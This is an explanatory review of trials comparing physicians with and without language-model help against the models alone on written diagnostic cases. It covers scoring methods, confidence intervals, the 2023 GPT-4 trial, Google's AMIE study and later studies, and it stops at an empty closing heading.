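# When diagnostic AI alone scores higher than physicians using the same AI

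## How physicians and language models are compared on diagnosis

Since 2023, researchers have run trials in which physicians diagnose written cases with help from a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. In several of these trials, researchers also tested the model alone on the same cases, and in several it scored higher than the physicians who could consult it. This seems odd, because a physician who pasted in the case and copied out the reply should have scored about as well as the model.

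In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave complex kidney cases to 97 participants, three quarters of them kidney specialists. Participants working without AI had the correct diagnosis among their first three guesses 37.2% of the time, compared with 57.5% for those who saw suggestions from GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone. The suggestions therefore closed about half of the gap between unaided participants and GPT-5. The conclusions such results can support depend a good deal on how researchers build the cases and score the answers.

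A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. Given a case and a question, it writes a reply one piece at a time, basing each piece on all the text before it. In most of these studies, it has only the text of the case and what it learned in training. It cannot examine the patient or order more tests.

McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, printed the exact instructions they gave to AMIE, a medical model that Google built on a base model from 2023. The instructions described AMIE as a medical assistant, gave the case, and asked for the ten most likely diagnoses, one per line. Physicians call such a list a differential diagnosis, meaning the conditions that could explain a patient's findings, often in order of likelihood. One sample reply lists Sézary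 syndrome, a rare lymphoma of the skin and blood, first and lupus tenth, with psoriasis and a severe drug reaction in between. The entries can overlap. Sézary syndrome is a form of cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, and the same reply lists "cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, not otherwise specified" eighth, so it contains fewer than ten distinct diagnoses.

### From patient record to vignette

The case is nearly always a vignette, a written summary, usually of a real patient, with the findings a reader needs to reason about the diagnosis. Researchers make one by taking a record with a known diagnosis and removing the part that reveals it. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) used confirmed cases from Peking Union Medical College Hospital and cut each narrative just before the diagnosis, or before a test, such as a genetic test, that would have settled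 it.

McDuff and colleagues used the clinicopathological conferences published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, in which an expert reasons through a hard case from Massachusetts General Hospital and pathology then confirms the diagnosis. They removed the final diagnosis, the expert's discussion and any later scans or biopsies. The physicians still had the admission images and tables of lab results, but AMIE, which could handle only text, received about a thousand words of prose.

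*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a late-2023 trial of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The researchers went further in editing their cases, replacing phrases that would give the diagnosis away to anyone who recognized them. For example, they changed "livedo reticularis" to a purple, red, lacy rash.

When a physician or model receives a vignette, someone has already done much of a physician's job by talking to the patient, examining them and deciding which findings to record. McDuff and colleagues acknowledge that nobody would have such a concise and coherent report at the start of a visit. Accuracy on real emergency cases has to be tested separately.

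Researchers were testing diagnostic programs on hard cases decades before language models existed. Ledley and Lusted (1959), in *Reasoning foundations of medical diagnosis*, applied logic and probability to the way physicians reason, and Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, credit them with proposing such tests. Berner, Webster and colleagues (1994), in *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems*, ran Dxplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR on 105 difficult case summaries that ten expert clinicians had written from actual patients. The programs' proportion of correct diagnoses ranged from 52% to 71%, and Kassirer (1994) gave them a C in *A Report Card on Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, an editorial in the same issue. Each program also suggested about two relevant diagnoses per case that the experts had not considered,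 along with a larger number of irrelevant ones. Berner, Webster and colleagues advised physicians to use the programs and pick out the relevant suggestions themselves. Berner, Maisiak and Cobbs (1999), in *Effects of a decision support system on physicians' diagnostic performance*, gave a diagnostic program to 108 physicians and measured how they did on written cases. The 1994 cases are still in use because their owners have never released them, so a model is unlikely to have memorized them. Goh and colleagues chose six of these cases, and the same six were used by Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, and by Brodeur and colleagues in one of their experiments, so three sets of results depend on the same six patients.

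### The three conditions

Three conditions recur in this research:

- **Physician with conventional resources.** The physician has the non-AI aids that physicians normally use. When McDuff and colleagues recorded what their clinicians opened, UpToDate, a medical reference work, came up in 34% of tasks, Google in 30% and PubMed, an index of medical papers, in 22%.
- **Assisted physician.** The physician may consult the AI, usually on top of the conventional resources, and gives the final answer.
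- **AI alone.** The model answers from a prompt that the researchers wrote, and no physician changes its answer.

The kidney trial is an exception to this pattern because the physicians without AI had no other resources to consult. Any decent reference work might therefore have produced some of the 20-point gain.

Researchers usually randomly assign physicians to work with or without the model, so that skill, experience and enthusiasm for AI tend to even out between the groups and any remaining difference is probably due to the model. In the rare-disease trial, two physicians from the same kind of department with similar experience got the same set of cases, one with the model and one without. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), each of 101 physicians answered six cases, some with AI available and some without, so each physician's performance can be compared with and without AI.

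AI alone is usually not part of the randomization, because the model can answer every case and has no career stage or specialty to balance between groups. As a secondary analysis, Goh and colleagues ran one prompt three times and mixed the results with the physicians' answers for grading. Everett and colleagues randomized physicians between two ways of working with an AI. The conventional-resources score came from what one group wrote before seeing the AI's opinion, and the AI-alone score came from a sample of the model's first replies to the other group. Bentegeac and colleagues label their comparison with GPT-5 as descriptive because it does not account for each physician answering several cases.

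The lack of random assignment matters less because the model and the physicians face the same cases. A bigger weakness is that an AI-alone score describes one model with one prompt. In the GPT-4 trial, the researchers refined that prompt over several rounds, while the physicians got no training in how to write theirs. The AI-alone score is therefore closer to what a practised user could get from the model than to what an ordinary user would get.

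Some studies do not randomize participants. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (2026), 42 orthopedic physicians diagnosed 40 cases unaided, then went through them again the same day with a model's suggestions. Seeing a case a second time may itself improve diagnosis, and a before-and-after design cannot separate that effect from the effect of the suggestions.

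A study can also have no arm in which the model works alone. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a trial with real patients in Kenya, randomized 103 clinical officers to two arms, one working with a language model and one without.

### Two kinds of score

Top-1 accuracy counts an answer as correct only if the true diagnosis is listed first, while top-10 accuracy counts it as correct if the true diagnosis appears anywhere in a list of up to ten. Suppose a 50-year-old man is tired, has lost weight, has low blood pressure and low blood sodium, and has darkened skin. He has Addison's disease, a failure of the adrenal glands. If a physician lists lung cancer, depression, underactive thyroid and Addison's disease, in that order, the answer is wrong under top-1 and right under top-10. McDuff and colleagues tested the language model AMIE on 302 real cases, and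 it listed the true diagnosis first in 29% of them and anywhere in its top ten in 59%.

The rule for what counts as a correct answer can affect the score more than the choice of model. Brodeur and colleagues tested o1-preview, a 2024 model that OpenAI has since replaced, on 143 of the journal's conference cases. The model listed the correct diagnosis first in 52% of cases and somewhere on its list in 78.3%. When the graders also accepted diagnoses that were very close or potentially helpful, the same answers scored 97.9%.

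List length can also bias the comparison, because a longer list is more likely to include the correct diagnosis. In the AMIE study, physicians typically listed six diagnoses and AMIE listed ten. McDuff and colleagues therefore cut each of AMIE's lists to the length of the physician's and recalculated its accuracy, which stayed at 59%.

In rubric scoring, by contrast, graders use a marking scheme to award points for parts of the reasoning as well as for the conclusion. Here is an invented ten-point rubric for the man with Addison's disease, with marks for two invented physicians.

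| What earns points | Maximum | Physician A | Physician B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible diagnoses on the list | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Findings for and against them | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Final diagnosis | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Next test to order | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 9 |

Physician A correctly diagnoses Addison's disease but gives no evidence and orders a somewhat useful test. Physician B weighs the findings carefully and settles on lung cancer, which is wrong but plausible enough to earn one point, then orders the cortisol measurement that would reveal the mistake. Only A is correct on top-1 accuracy, but B scores 90% on the rubric and A scores 60%. A rubric score of 90% therefore does not mean that 90% of patients were diagnosed correctly.

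Researchers still have good reasons to use a rubric. Goh and colleagues, who built one for the GPT-4 trial, regarded accuracy alone as a shallow measure of how physicians reason, and B's patient might well do better than a patient whose physician guessed right and then ordered the wrong test. But a rubric gives credit only for what is written. A physician who considers a contrary finding but doesn't type it gets no credit for it, which may favor a model that can write at length without tiring. Everett and colleagues partly addressed this problem. Their AI offered five diagnoses and the physicians gave three, so the graders marked only the AI's first three.

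Studies usually report scores with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. o1-preview scored 78.3% on 143 cases, with an interval from 70.7% to 84.8%. On the six cases from the 1994 set, Brodeur and colleagues estimated that the model scored 18.6 percentage points higher than physicians who had used GPT-4, with an interval from −2.0 to 39.3. That interval is compatible with either a very large advantage or none. An interval that includes zero does not prove that two groups are equal. For example, *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, interprets the GPT-4 trial's main result as ruling out a large benefit from the model but not a modest one.

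Blinded grading means that the graders do not know whether a physician or a model wrote the answer, so their opinion of AI cannot affect the scores. Blinding can fail if the model's style reveals which answers it wrote. To check for this in their emergency-room experiment, Brodeur and colleagues asked two graders to guess the source of each list. One chose "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%.

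### Two meanings of "defer"

Asking whether a physician should defer to a model that scores higher can mean asking whose answer is more likely to be right or who has the authority to act. A physician who defers in belief adopts the model's answer because the model is reliable, even when the physician's own reasoning leads to a different one. Deferring in authority means letting the model's answer determine what happens to the patient.

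People often accept someone's judgment without letting that person decide what to do, or the reverse. A surgeon may accept a radiologist's reading of a scan and still decide whether to operate. A junior doctor may carry out a senior colleague's order despite thinking the colleague is mistaken.

Vignette scores are evidence about whose diagnosis to believe, at least for cases like those in the test. They do not settle who should sign the prescription or who is responsible for the harm if it is wrong, but trial reports often take a position on authority anyway. McDuff and colleagues write that clinicians must not lose sight of their "ultimate authority and responsibility" for managing patients. This is a claim about the physician's role and does not depend on AMIE's score. Goh and colleagues warn against reading their results as support for diagnosis by AI "without physician oversight". Their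 reasons mostly concern the evidence, since clinicians had prepared the vignettes and the trial did not test interviewing or data collection. Better evidence could weaken this objection but would do little to weaken McDuff and colleagues' claim.

*Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a 2026 review, found four patient-facing systems that researchers had studied live or prospectively. AI took over tasks such as reception, information gathering and document preparation, but a nurse or physician kept clinical authority in all four.

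The assisted physician in a diagnostic trial also has authority, because the design lets the physician give the final answer. In each case, the physician still has to decide whether to believe the model's answer, and can adopt it or override it by keeping or choosing a conflicting one.

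## The 2023 trial of GPT-4 with 50 physicians

In the trial, physicians who could consult GPT-4 scored about the same as physicians who could not, and GPT-4 alone scored well above both groups. The Star's *AI chatbots defeated doctors at diagnosing illness* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times article, quotes Adam Rodman, one of the trial's senior authors, who had expected chatbots to help physicians and was "shocked" by the result. The headline overstates the result because GPT-4's score rests on only 18 answers, and most of the points were for written reasoning, with only a few for the diagnosis itself.

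### How the trial worked

Goh and colleagues recruited 50 US-licensed physicians through email lists at Stanford University, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and the University of Virginia. Twenty-six were attendings, who have finished their training, and 24 were residents, who have not. Forty-four worked in internal medicine, and the median physician had been in practice for three years. More than half had little or no experience with ChatGPT: eight had never used it, six had tried it once, and 15 used it less than once a month.

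Each group had 13 attendings and 12 residents, assigned at random. Physicians in one group could use GPT-4, through a ChatGPT Plus account, along with any conventional resources they wanted. The others had only the conventional resources and were explicitly told not to use a language model. Nobody told the first group when to consult GPT-4 or what to ask it. Goh and colleagues left this open because many hospitals were giving their staff chatbots with little or no training, and they wanted to know what that would achieve. Three of the first group's 25 chat logs went missing, but the physicians in the other 22 had all at least tried the model, so the result cannot be explained by physicians ignoring it altogether.

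Each physician took part in a one-hour session, 39 by video and 11 in a computer room. They worked through up to six vignettes in random order and were told to put quality ahead of finishing. The median physician completed five. Four of the researchers had chosen the six vignettes from the 105 cases of the 1994 study, excluding very rare diseases and cases with only a few plausible diagnoses.

For each vignette, the physician typed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis, and up to three next steps, such as tests. Physicians spent about nine minutes on each case, which included reading it and filling in as many as 13 entries.

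### What the assisted physicians gained

Physicians' median score per case was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. Goh and colleagues estimated the difference at 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), after adjusting for differences in case difficulty and for each physician answering several cases. An earlier version of the paper, *Influence of a Large Language Model on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), gives the medians as 76.3% and 73.7%, which equal 14.5 and 14 points on the trial's 19-point scale.

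The researchers had planned for enough cases to have a better than 80% chance of detecting an 8-point difference. They could easily have missed a true gain of 3 or 4 points.

The researchers also compared physicians by seniority and by how often they had used ChatGPT. The differences in the last column come from a statistical model, so they do not match the differences between the medians.

| Physicians | Median with GPT-4 | Median without GPT-4 | Estimated difference in points (95% interval) |
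|---|---|---|---|
| All | 76.3% | 73.7% | 1.6 (−4.4 to 7.6) |
| Attendings | 78.9% | 75.0% | 0.5 (−8.9 to 9.9) |
| Residents | 76.3% | 73.7% | 2.8 (−5.5 to 11.1) |
| Used ChatGPT less than monthly | 76.3% | 76.3% | −0.5 (−7.7 to 6.7) |
| Used ChatGPT more than monthly | 78.9% | 73.7% | 4.5 (−6.7 to 15.7) |

These figures are from the preprint. The journal version gives the interval for attendings as −9 to 1, which looks like a misprint, since an interval of this kind should be roughly centered on the estimate.

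The trial is too small to show whether practice using ChatGPT helps physicians benefit from GPT-4. Regular ChatGPT users had the largest estimated gain, but only nine of the physicians with GPT-4 were regular users, and the interval runs from a loss of about 7 points to a gain of about 16.

The results for time are just as uncertain. The median case took 519 seconds with GPT-4 and 565 without it. The adjusted difference was 82 seconds in favor of GPT-4, with an interval from 195 seconds faster to 31 seconds slower. *Can AI Improve Medical Diagnostic Accuracy?*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), reports that physicians with ChatGPT finished more than a minute faster on average. In it, Ethan Goh, one of the trial's lead authors, says that the time savings alone could justify using such models. According to the more cautious journal paper, the data did not confirm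 any difference in time.

The estimate looks better for GPT-4 on a secondary outcome, the accuracy of the final diagnosis. Goh and colleagues reported it as an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). When they counted a final diagnosis as correct if it was at least partly right, the odds were 1.9 times as high with GPT-4 (interval 0.9 to 4.0). When they kept three grades (incorrect, partly correct and most correct), the odds of a better grade were 1.4 times as high with GPT-4 (interval 0.7 to 2.8).

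Suppose, for illustration, that physicians without GPT-4 were at least partly right in 70% of cases. Their odds would be 70 to 30, or about 2.3. Multiplying by 1.9 gives odds of about 4.4, or 82% of cases. The ends of the interval correspond to 68% and 90%.

GPT-4 may have helped physicians reach the right diagnosis by a worthwhile amount, or not at all. The preprint's conclusion included a possible benefit to the final diagnosis, but the journal version left it out. That caution was reasonable because both intervals include no effect and the researchers had not corrected for testing several secondary outcomes. Still, the trial is not good evidence that GPT-4 was useless to the physicians who had it.

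### What a score of 92% measures

GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, or 17.5 points out of 19. This is the share of rubric points it earned, not the share of diagnoses it got right.

A physician or model earns one point for each of three plausible diagnoses. For each diagnosis, the findings that support it earn up to two points and the findings against it earn up to two more, for a maximum of 12. The final diagnosis is worth two points if it is the best answer and one if it is only plausible or not specific enough. The next steps are worth another two. Everett and colleagues, who later used the same rubric, group the final diagnosis and the next steps together as the decisions a clinician would act on. Those decisions account for four of the 19 points.

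Goh and colleagues published one of their six cases as an example. A 76-year-old man has severe pain in his lower back, buttocks and calves when he walks. The pain began a few days after physicians widened one of his coronary arteries with a balloon and gave him heparin, a blood thinner, for 48 hours. He feels feverish and tired, he has become anemic, and waste products that his kidneys should remove are building up in his blood. The correct diagnosis is cholesterol embolism, in which bits of cholesterol break off an artery wall and lodge in smaller vessels downstream.

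Here are scores for three invented answers to this case. All three answers list cholesterol embolism, internal bleeding caused by the heparin, and kidney damage from the dye injected during such a procedure. The scores assume graders would accept all three diagnoses as plausible.

| What earns points | Maximum | Brief notes, right diagnosis | Full notes, right diagnosis | Full notes, wrong diagnosis |
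|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three plausible diagnoses | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Findings for each | 6 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Findings against each | 6 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Final diagnosis | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Next steps | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 19 | 11 | 18 | 17 |
| Score | 100% | 58% | 95% | 89% |

The physician with brief notes recognizes the disease at once. As supporting findings, they write "recent angioplasty, kidneys" but omit the leg pain and fever, so they earn one of two points. They are just as brief about the other two candidate diagnoses. Under findings against, they write only that bleeding would not explain the calf pain, and they leave the other two boxes blank. They name the right disease and order the right tests but score 58%, while someone who writes everything out and wrongly settles on bleeding scores 89%.

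The gap can be even wider. A physician who leaves the findings blank but lists three plausible diagnoses, picks the right one and orders the right tests gets seven points, or 37%. An answer that is perfect except for a final diagnosis that is only plausible gets 18 points, or 95%. GPT-4 could therefore have reached its median of 17.5 points with every final diagnosis correct, or with far fewer correct. The main article reports only a total score for GPT-4 alone, not how many of its 18 final diagnoses were correct.

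Physicians probably lost points by being brief. Jonathan Chen, another senior author, told Stanford HAI that people who feel they have a diagnosis may not "waste time or space" on explaining it. The rubric also gives zero for both a wrong finding and a missing one, so writing down a doubtful finding can't lower the score. But it takes time, and a physician with nine minutes for a case may well leave it out.

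The physicians knew that the form asked for findings both for and against each diagnosis, and GPT-4 did better at the same task. But the score doesn't measure how often GPT-4's diagnosis was right, which physicians would need to know before deferring to it.

Goh and colleagues also checked the rubric by calculating Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely scores on the parts of a test rise and fall together and approaches 1 when they move in step. Alpha was 0.64 for the whole rubric and rose to 0.67 without the final diagnosis. Removing a part that tracks the others well normally lowers alpha, so people who wrote good lists of findings were apparently not much more likely to get the diagnosis right.

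Grading also took judgment. Three physicians from the research team graded the answers blind, two per answer. When the two totals differed by more than 10%, the graders met and tried to agree. Before these meetings, their agreement was fairly good, with a weighted kappa of 0.66, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The article does not report whether the graders could recognize GPT-4's style, which Brodeur and colleagues checked in their later emergency-room experiment.

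### How far to trust the GPT-4 score

GPT-4 went through the six cases three times, producing 18 answers, compared with 244 completed answers from the physicians. Repeating a case shows how much the chatbot's answers vary between sessions, but not how it would do on a different patient, for which the sample is six cases. Goh and colleagues partly accounted for this by analyzing the three runs as repeated attempts by a single participant.

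GPT-4 alone scored an estimated 16 points higher than physicians with conventional resources, with an interval from 2 to 30. It very probably did better than those physicians on this rubric, but it is much less clear whether its lead was small or large.

This test also leaves out the physicians who had GPT-4. The paper reports no test against them, though it states that the model "performed significantly better than both groups of humans". The preprint puts GPT-4 15.5 points ahead of the unassisted physicians and the assisted physicians 1.6 points ahead of the unassisted ones, so GPT-4 would be about 14 points ahead of the assisted physicians. If the margin of error is the same as for the published 15.5-point lead, about 14 points either way, the confidence interval would run from roughly zero to 28. The best guess is still a large lead for GPT-4, but the trial's best-known comparison is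 only on the edge of statistical significance, which the abstract doesn't mention.

In a study by Everett and colleagues, AI-alone answers to the same vignettes had a median score of 89.5% with a different prompt and different graders. GPT-4's high scores on these six cases evidently did not depend on one prompt or one set of graders. How it would have scored on other cases is still unknown.

According to the journal version of the paper, the prompt was "0-shot", meaning that it contained no worked example. According to the preprint, it was "few-shot" and included the same example that the physicians received. Because the rubric rewarded complete answers, an example of one could have affected GPT-4's score considerably, but if the preprint is right, the physicians at least had the same example.

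This trial tested a model from 2023 that newer ones have replaced. One of the newer models outperformed a large group of physicians in a study covered by Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing patients* (2026).

### What the researchers concluded

Goh and colleagues concluded that giving physicians access to a language model will not by itself improve their diagnostic reasoning. They suggested training physicians to write better prompts, or building ready-made prompts into hospital software. Both ideas assume that poor prompting held the physicians back, but *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial did not test this or any other explanation for the gap.

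The researchers warn against AI diagnosis without physician oversight, partly because of how clinicians prepared the vignettes. According to the preprint, the clinicians had "specific and answerable diagnostic questions in mind", which leaves a reader with little irrelevant detail to sort through. The journal version adds that the trial took place outside any clinical setting, and that knowing the setting is fundamental to good decisions.

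In the Stanford HAI article, Goh also advised physicians to vet the AI's responses rather than treat them as final. This may be good advice, but the trial's scores do not support it. Physicians in the trial were free to vet GPT-4's responses, and the answers they submitted scored lower than GPT-4's own. The case for vetting has to rest on other grounds, such as what a physician learns by talking to the patient or the harm that some mistakes can do. The rubric could not measure that harm, because a dangerous error and an empty box both scored zero.

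## Other trials and pooled results

McDuff and colleagues tested AMIE on far more cases than the six in the GPT-4 trial, in a study posted in 2023 and published in *Nature* in 2025. Physicians listed the true diagnosis much more often with AMIE than without it, but AMIE alone listed it more often than physicians using it.

### Google's study of 302 published cases

Twenty internists with a median of nine years' experience took part. Two of them read each case, and each first listed at least three diagnoses without looking anything up. Both then revised their lists using search engines and other conventional resources, and one of the two, chosen at random, could also use AMIE. Specialists who had the full published report judged whether each list included the final diagnosis.

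AMIE alone had the correct diagnosis in its top ten in 59.1% of cases. Physicians listed it in 51.7% of cases with AMIE and 44.4% with search. For physicians with no help, the paper gives both 33.6% and 36.1%. The reason can be worked out from the number of lists that changed. With search, 37 lists gained the correct diagnosis and 12 lost it, a net gain of 8.3 percentage points, so these lists must have started at 36.1%. With AMIE, 73 lists gained it and 11 lost it, a net gain of 20.5 points from a start of about 31.1%. The average of the two starting scores is 33.6%, the paper's other figure.

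The lists that physicians later revised with AMIE therefore happened to start 5 points behind those revised with search. AMIE's advantage over search was 7 points in final scores and 12 points in gains. An estimate that adjusted for the uneven start would probably fall between the two.

Physicians who used AMIE closed almost three quarters of the gap between their starting score and AMIE's. It is surprising that they didn't close all of it, because they also had the images and lab tables that AMIE lacked. They also needed no prompting skill to get AMIE's list, because the chat window already contained the case and the researchers supplied a first question that asked for the ten most likely diagnoses and the reasons for them. Physicians could list up to ten diagnoses, so they could have copied all of AMIE's.

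McDuff and colleagues do not know whether AMIE's lead would have grown if the model had received the images. In the 2023 preprint, they mention earlier evidence that images do not always help models on these cases.

AMIE helped physicians much less with choosing a leading diagnosis. They put the correct one first in 25.2% of cases with AMIE and 24.3% with search, compared with 15.9% before they had either. AMIE alone did so in 29.2%. Compared with search, AMIE apparently helped mainly by making physicians' lists more complete, and part of that benefit may come from the lists being longer. The median list had six diagnoses before any help, seven after search and eight after AMIE.

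A model can also score well on published cases because they were in its training data. McDuff and colleagues searched AMIE's training text for long passages from the cases and found none from cases published in 2022 or 2023. On the roughly 60 cases without any overlap, AMIE scored 55.4% and physicians using it scored 52.3%, a difference of about two cases. Memorization may have contributed to AMIE's lead on the older cases, or the lead may have shrunk by chance.

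AMIE's scores are well below those of later models. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 such cases, compared with 15.9% for 20 internists. The 15.9% matches what the physicians in McDuff and colleagues' study scored before they could look anything up. With search, those physicians reached 24.3%, which is a fairer comparison but still far below o3's score.

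### GPT-4 and patient management

Many of the researchers behind the GPT-4 diagnosis trial also tested the model on management, which means deciding what tests and treatment a patient should have. In the management trial, physicians with GPT-4 scored about as well as GPT-4 alone. The trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2025), gave five vignettes to 92 physicians, about three quarters of them attendings. As in the diagnosis trial, half could use GPT-4 and half had only conventional resources. Physicians received information about each patient in stages and answered open-ended questions along the way.

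The physicians' mean score was 43.0% with GPT-4 and 35.7% without it. After adjusting for differences between physicians and cases, the researchers estimated the gain at 6.5 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone, which answered each case five times, scored 43.7%.

The trial could easily have missed a real gap between GPT-4 alone and physicians using it, since the interval for that comparison runs from 7 points in the physicians' favor to 9 points in GPT-4's. GPT-4's lead over physicians without AI is also uncertain, at an estimated 7.3 points with an interval from −0.7 to 15.4. GPT-4 may not have been much better at these tasks than physicians without AI. If so, matching it was easier for the physicians using it than in the diagnosis trial, where GPT-4's estimated lead was 16 points.

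The type of task may also matter. A diagnostic case usually has one right answer, so a physician who has settled on the wrong disease must give it up to benefit from the AI's better suggestion. Management questions often have several reasonable answers. Goh and colleagues give the example of a 2-centimeter nodule found by chance in a patient's lung. An immediate biopsy may suit a hospital patient who is unlikely to come back, while repeated scans may suit someone with a limited life expectancy. A physician writing a management plan can add a point from GPT-4, such as asking what the patient wants, without dropping anything already in the plan.

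As in the diagnosis trial, the scoring took no points off for wrong answers, so it favored additions of this kind. Longer answers tended to score higher, by about 0.3 points for every 100 characters. When the researchers adjusted for length, the estimated gain from GPT-4 fell from 6.5 points to 3.7 (interval 0.7 to 6.7). They also rated the answers for possible harm and found little difference. They judged 4.2% of the answers written with GPT-4 highly likely to cause harm, compared with 2.9% of those written without it. For a medium likelihood of harm, the figures were 8.5% with GPT-4 and 11.4% without it.

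Physicians with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case. The researchers suggest that consulting it may have given physicians a "time out" to think harder about the patient. But the extra time alone does not explain the result, because the estimated gain was still 5.4 points after they adjusted for it.

On the questions in this trial that tested diagnostic decisions, physicians with GPT-4 gained an estimated 12.1 points (interval 3.1 to 21.0), about twice their gain on management questions. This counts against the idea that management is simply easier to improve with AI than diagnosis. The overall results of the two GPT-4 trials also differ less than they appear to. A true gain of 6 points would fit both, since the interval for the diagnosis trial extended to 8.

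Newer models do not appear to be weaker at management either. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 29 vignettes and found that the models did worst at differential diagnosis and better at final diagnosis and management. A model much better than GPT-4 could therefore score higher on management, as well as diagnosis, than the physicians who use it.

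### Studies from 2025 and 2026

In the kidney trial by Bentegeac and colleagues, physicians who saw GPT-5's suggestions scored about 20 points below GPT-5. The gap was about as large for mid-career physicians in *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*. The researchers first ran four models on 40 cases, one for each disease. Three of the models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each named the right disease in 36 cases (90%). The researchers then showed physicians the suggestions of one of these three. Mid-career physicians' accuracy rose from 42.2% to 68.8%, and senior physicians' accuracy rose from 58.7% to 83.3%. Some of that improvement may have come from seeing the cases twice.

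The table lists these results alongside the earlier ones. The last column gives the share of the gap that assisted physicians closed, which is their gain over physicians without AI divided by the lead of AI alone over that same group.

| Study | AI | Measure | Without AI | Assisted physician | AI alone | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McDuff and colleagues | AMIE | Top-10 accuracy | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% | 50% |
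| Goh and colleagues (2024), diagnosis | GPT-4 | Median rubric score | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Goh and colleagues (2025), management | GPT-4 | Mean rubric score | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI gives first opinion | Customized GPT | Rubric score | 75% | 85% | 90% | 67% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI gives second opinion | Customized GPT | Rubric score | 75% | 82% | 90% | 47% |
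| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-5 | Top-3 accuracy | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | 51% |
| Orthopedic rare diseases, mid-career | 2025 model | Top-1 accuracy | 42.2% | 68.8% | 90% | 56% |
| Orthopedic rare diseases, senior | 2025 model | Top-1 accuracy | 58.7% | 83.3% | 90% | 79% |

In every row, AI alone has the highest score and physicians without AI have the lowest. The share of that gap closed by physicians using AI varies widely. These shares are rough because each is a ratio of two uncertain differences, and the 91% for management is compatible with assisted physicians scoring higher than GPT-4. The kidney and orthopedic figures probably also overstate the AI's advantage, because physicians without it had no reference works.

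Even so, physicians closed about half the gap or more in every row except the 2023 diagnosis trial. That trial, which made this pattern famous, is therefore a poor guide to how much physicians usually gain from a model, at least on written cases.

The table is also a poor guide to how often AI beats physicians, because several of these studies used cases that researchers had picked for being difficult or rare. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a 2026 review by Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, who found that language models outperformed the human comparison group in only 33% of head-to-head comparisons. The models won less often when the tasks were more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. Many of the models compared are presumably older than GPT-5, so the figure may understate what current models can do.

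Physicians' experience may also affect how much AI helps them, but the evidence conflicts. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, asked 28 physicians to diagnose five patients each, before and after seeing ten suggestions from OpenAI's o1. Less experienced physicians improved significantly, but blood specialists did not. When o1's suggestions didn't include the correct diagnosis, physicians often failed to improve, and some got worse. With only seven physicians at each level of experience, the study could have missed a modest benefit for specialists. In the kidney trial, Bentegeac and colleagues found no clear difference between specialists and other physicians, but warn that their trial was too small to rule one out.

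### When physicians with AI match or beat it

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 study, used simulated visits instead of written vignettes. Physicians using the AI had 1.24 times the odds of success of AI alone (interval 0.45 to 3.44), so they could have done much better or much worse than the AI. Physicians without the AI had 0.56 times the odds of AI alone, and that interval also includes no difference. The researchers say these comparisons do not establish any advantage from combining physicians and AI.

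Physicians using AI had a clearer advantage in a writing task. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* (2026) compared explanations about end-of-life care in an intensive care unit written by physicians, by an AI, and by physicians revising an AI's draft. Thirty healthcare professionals rated their medical validity. An estimated 85.4% of the revised drafts scored 4 or more, compared with 64.6% of the physicians' own explanations and 53.3% of the AI's. The AI alone did not outscore physicians in this task, and a physician editing a draft can keep the good sentences and fix the bad ones, which is harder to do with a single diagnosis.

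In diagnosis, too, physicians can add to a stronger AI's accuracy if they don't have to make the final choice. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025) used a statistical rule to combine separate diagnoses from physicians and five language models. Across more than 2,100 vignettes and over 40,000 diagnoses, the mixed groups were more accurate than physicians alone or models alone. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* attributes this to physicians and models making different errors, which partly cancel out. Physicians evidently know things about these cases that the models miss, so an assisted physician who scores below the AI has failed to combine two useful sources of information, even if the AI is the better one.

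### Helping the physician and beating the AI

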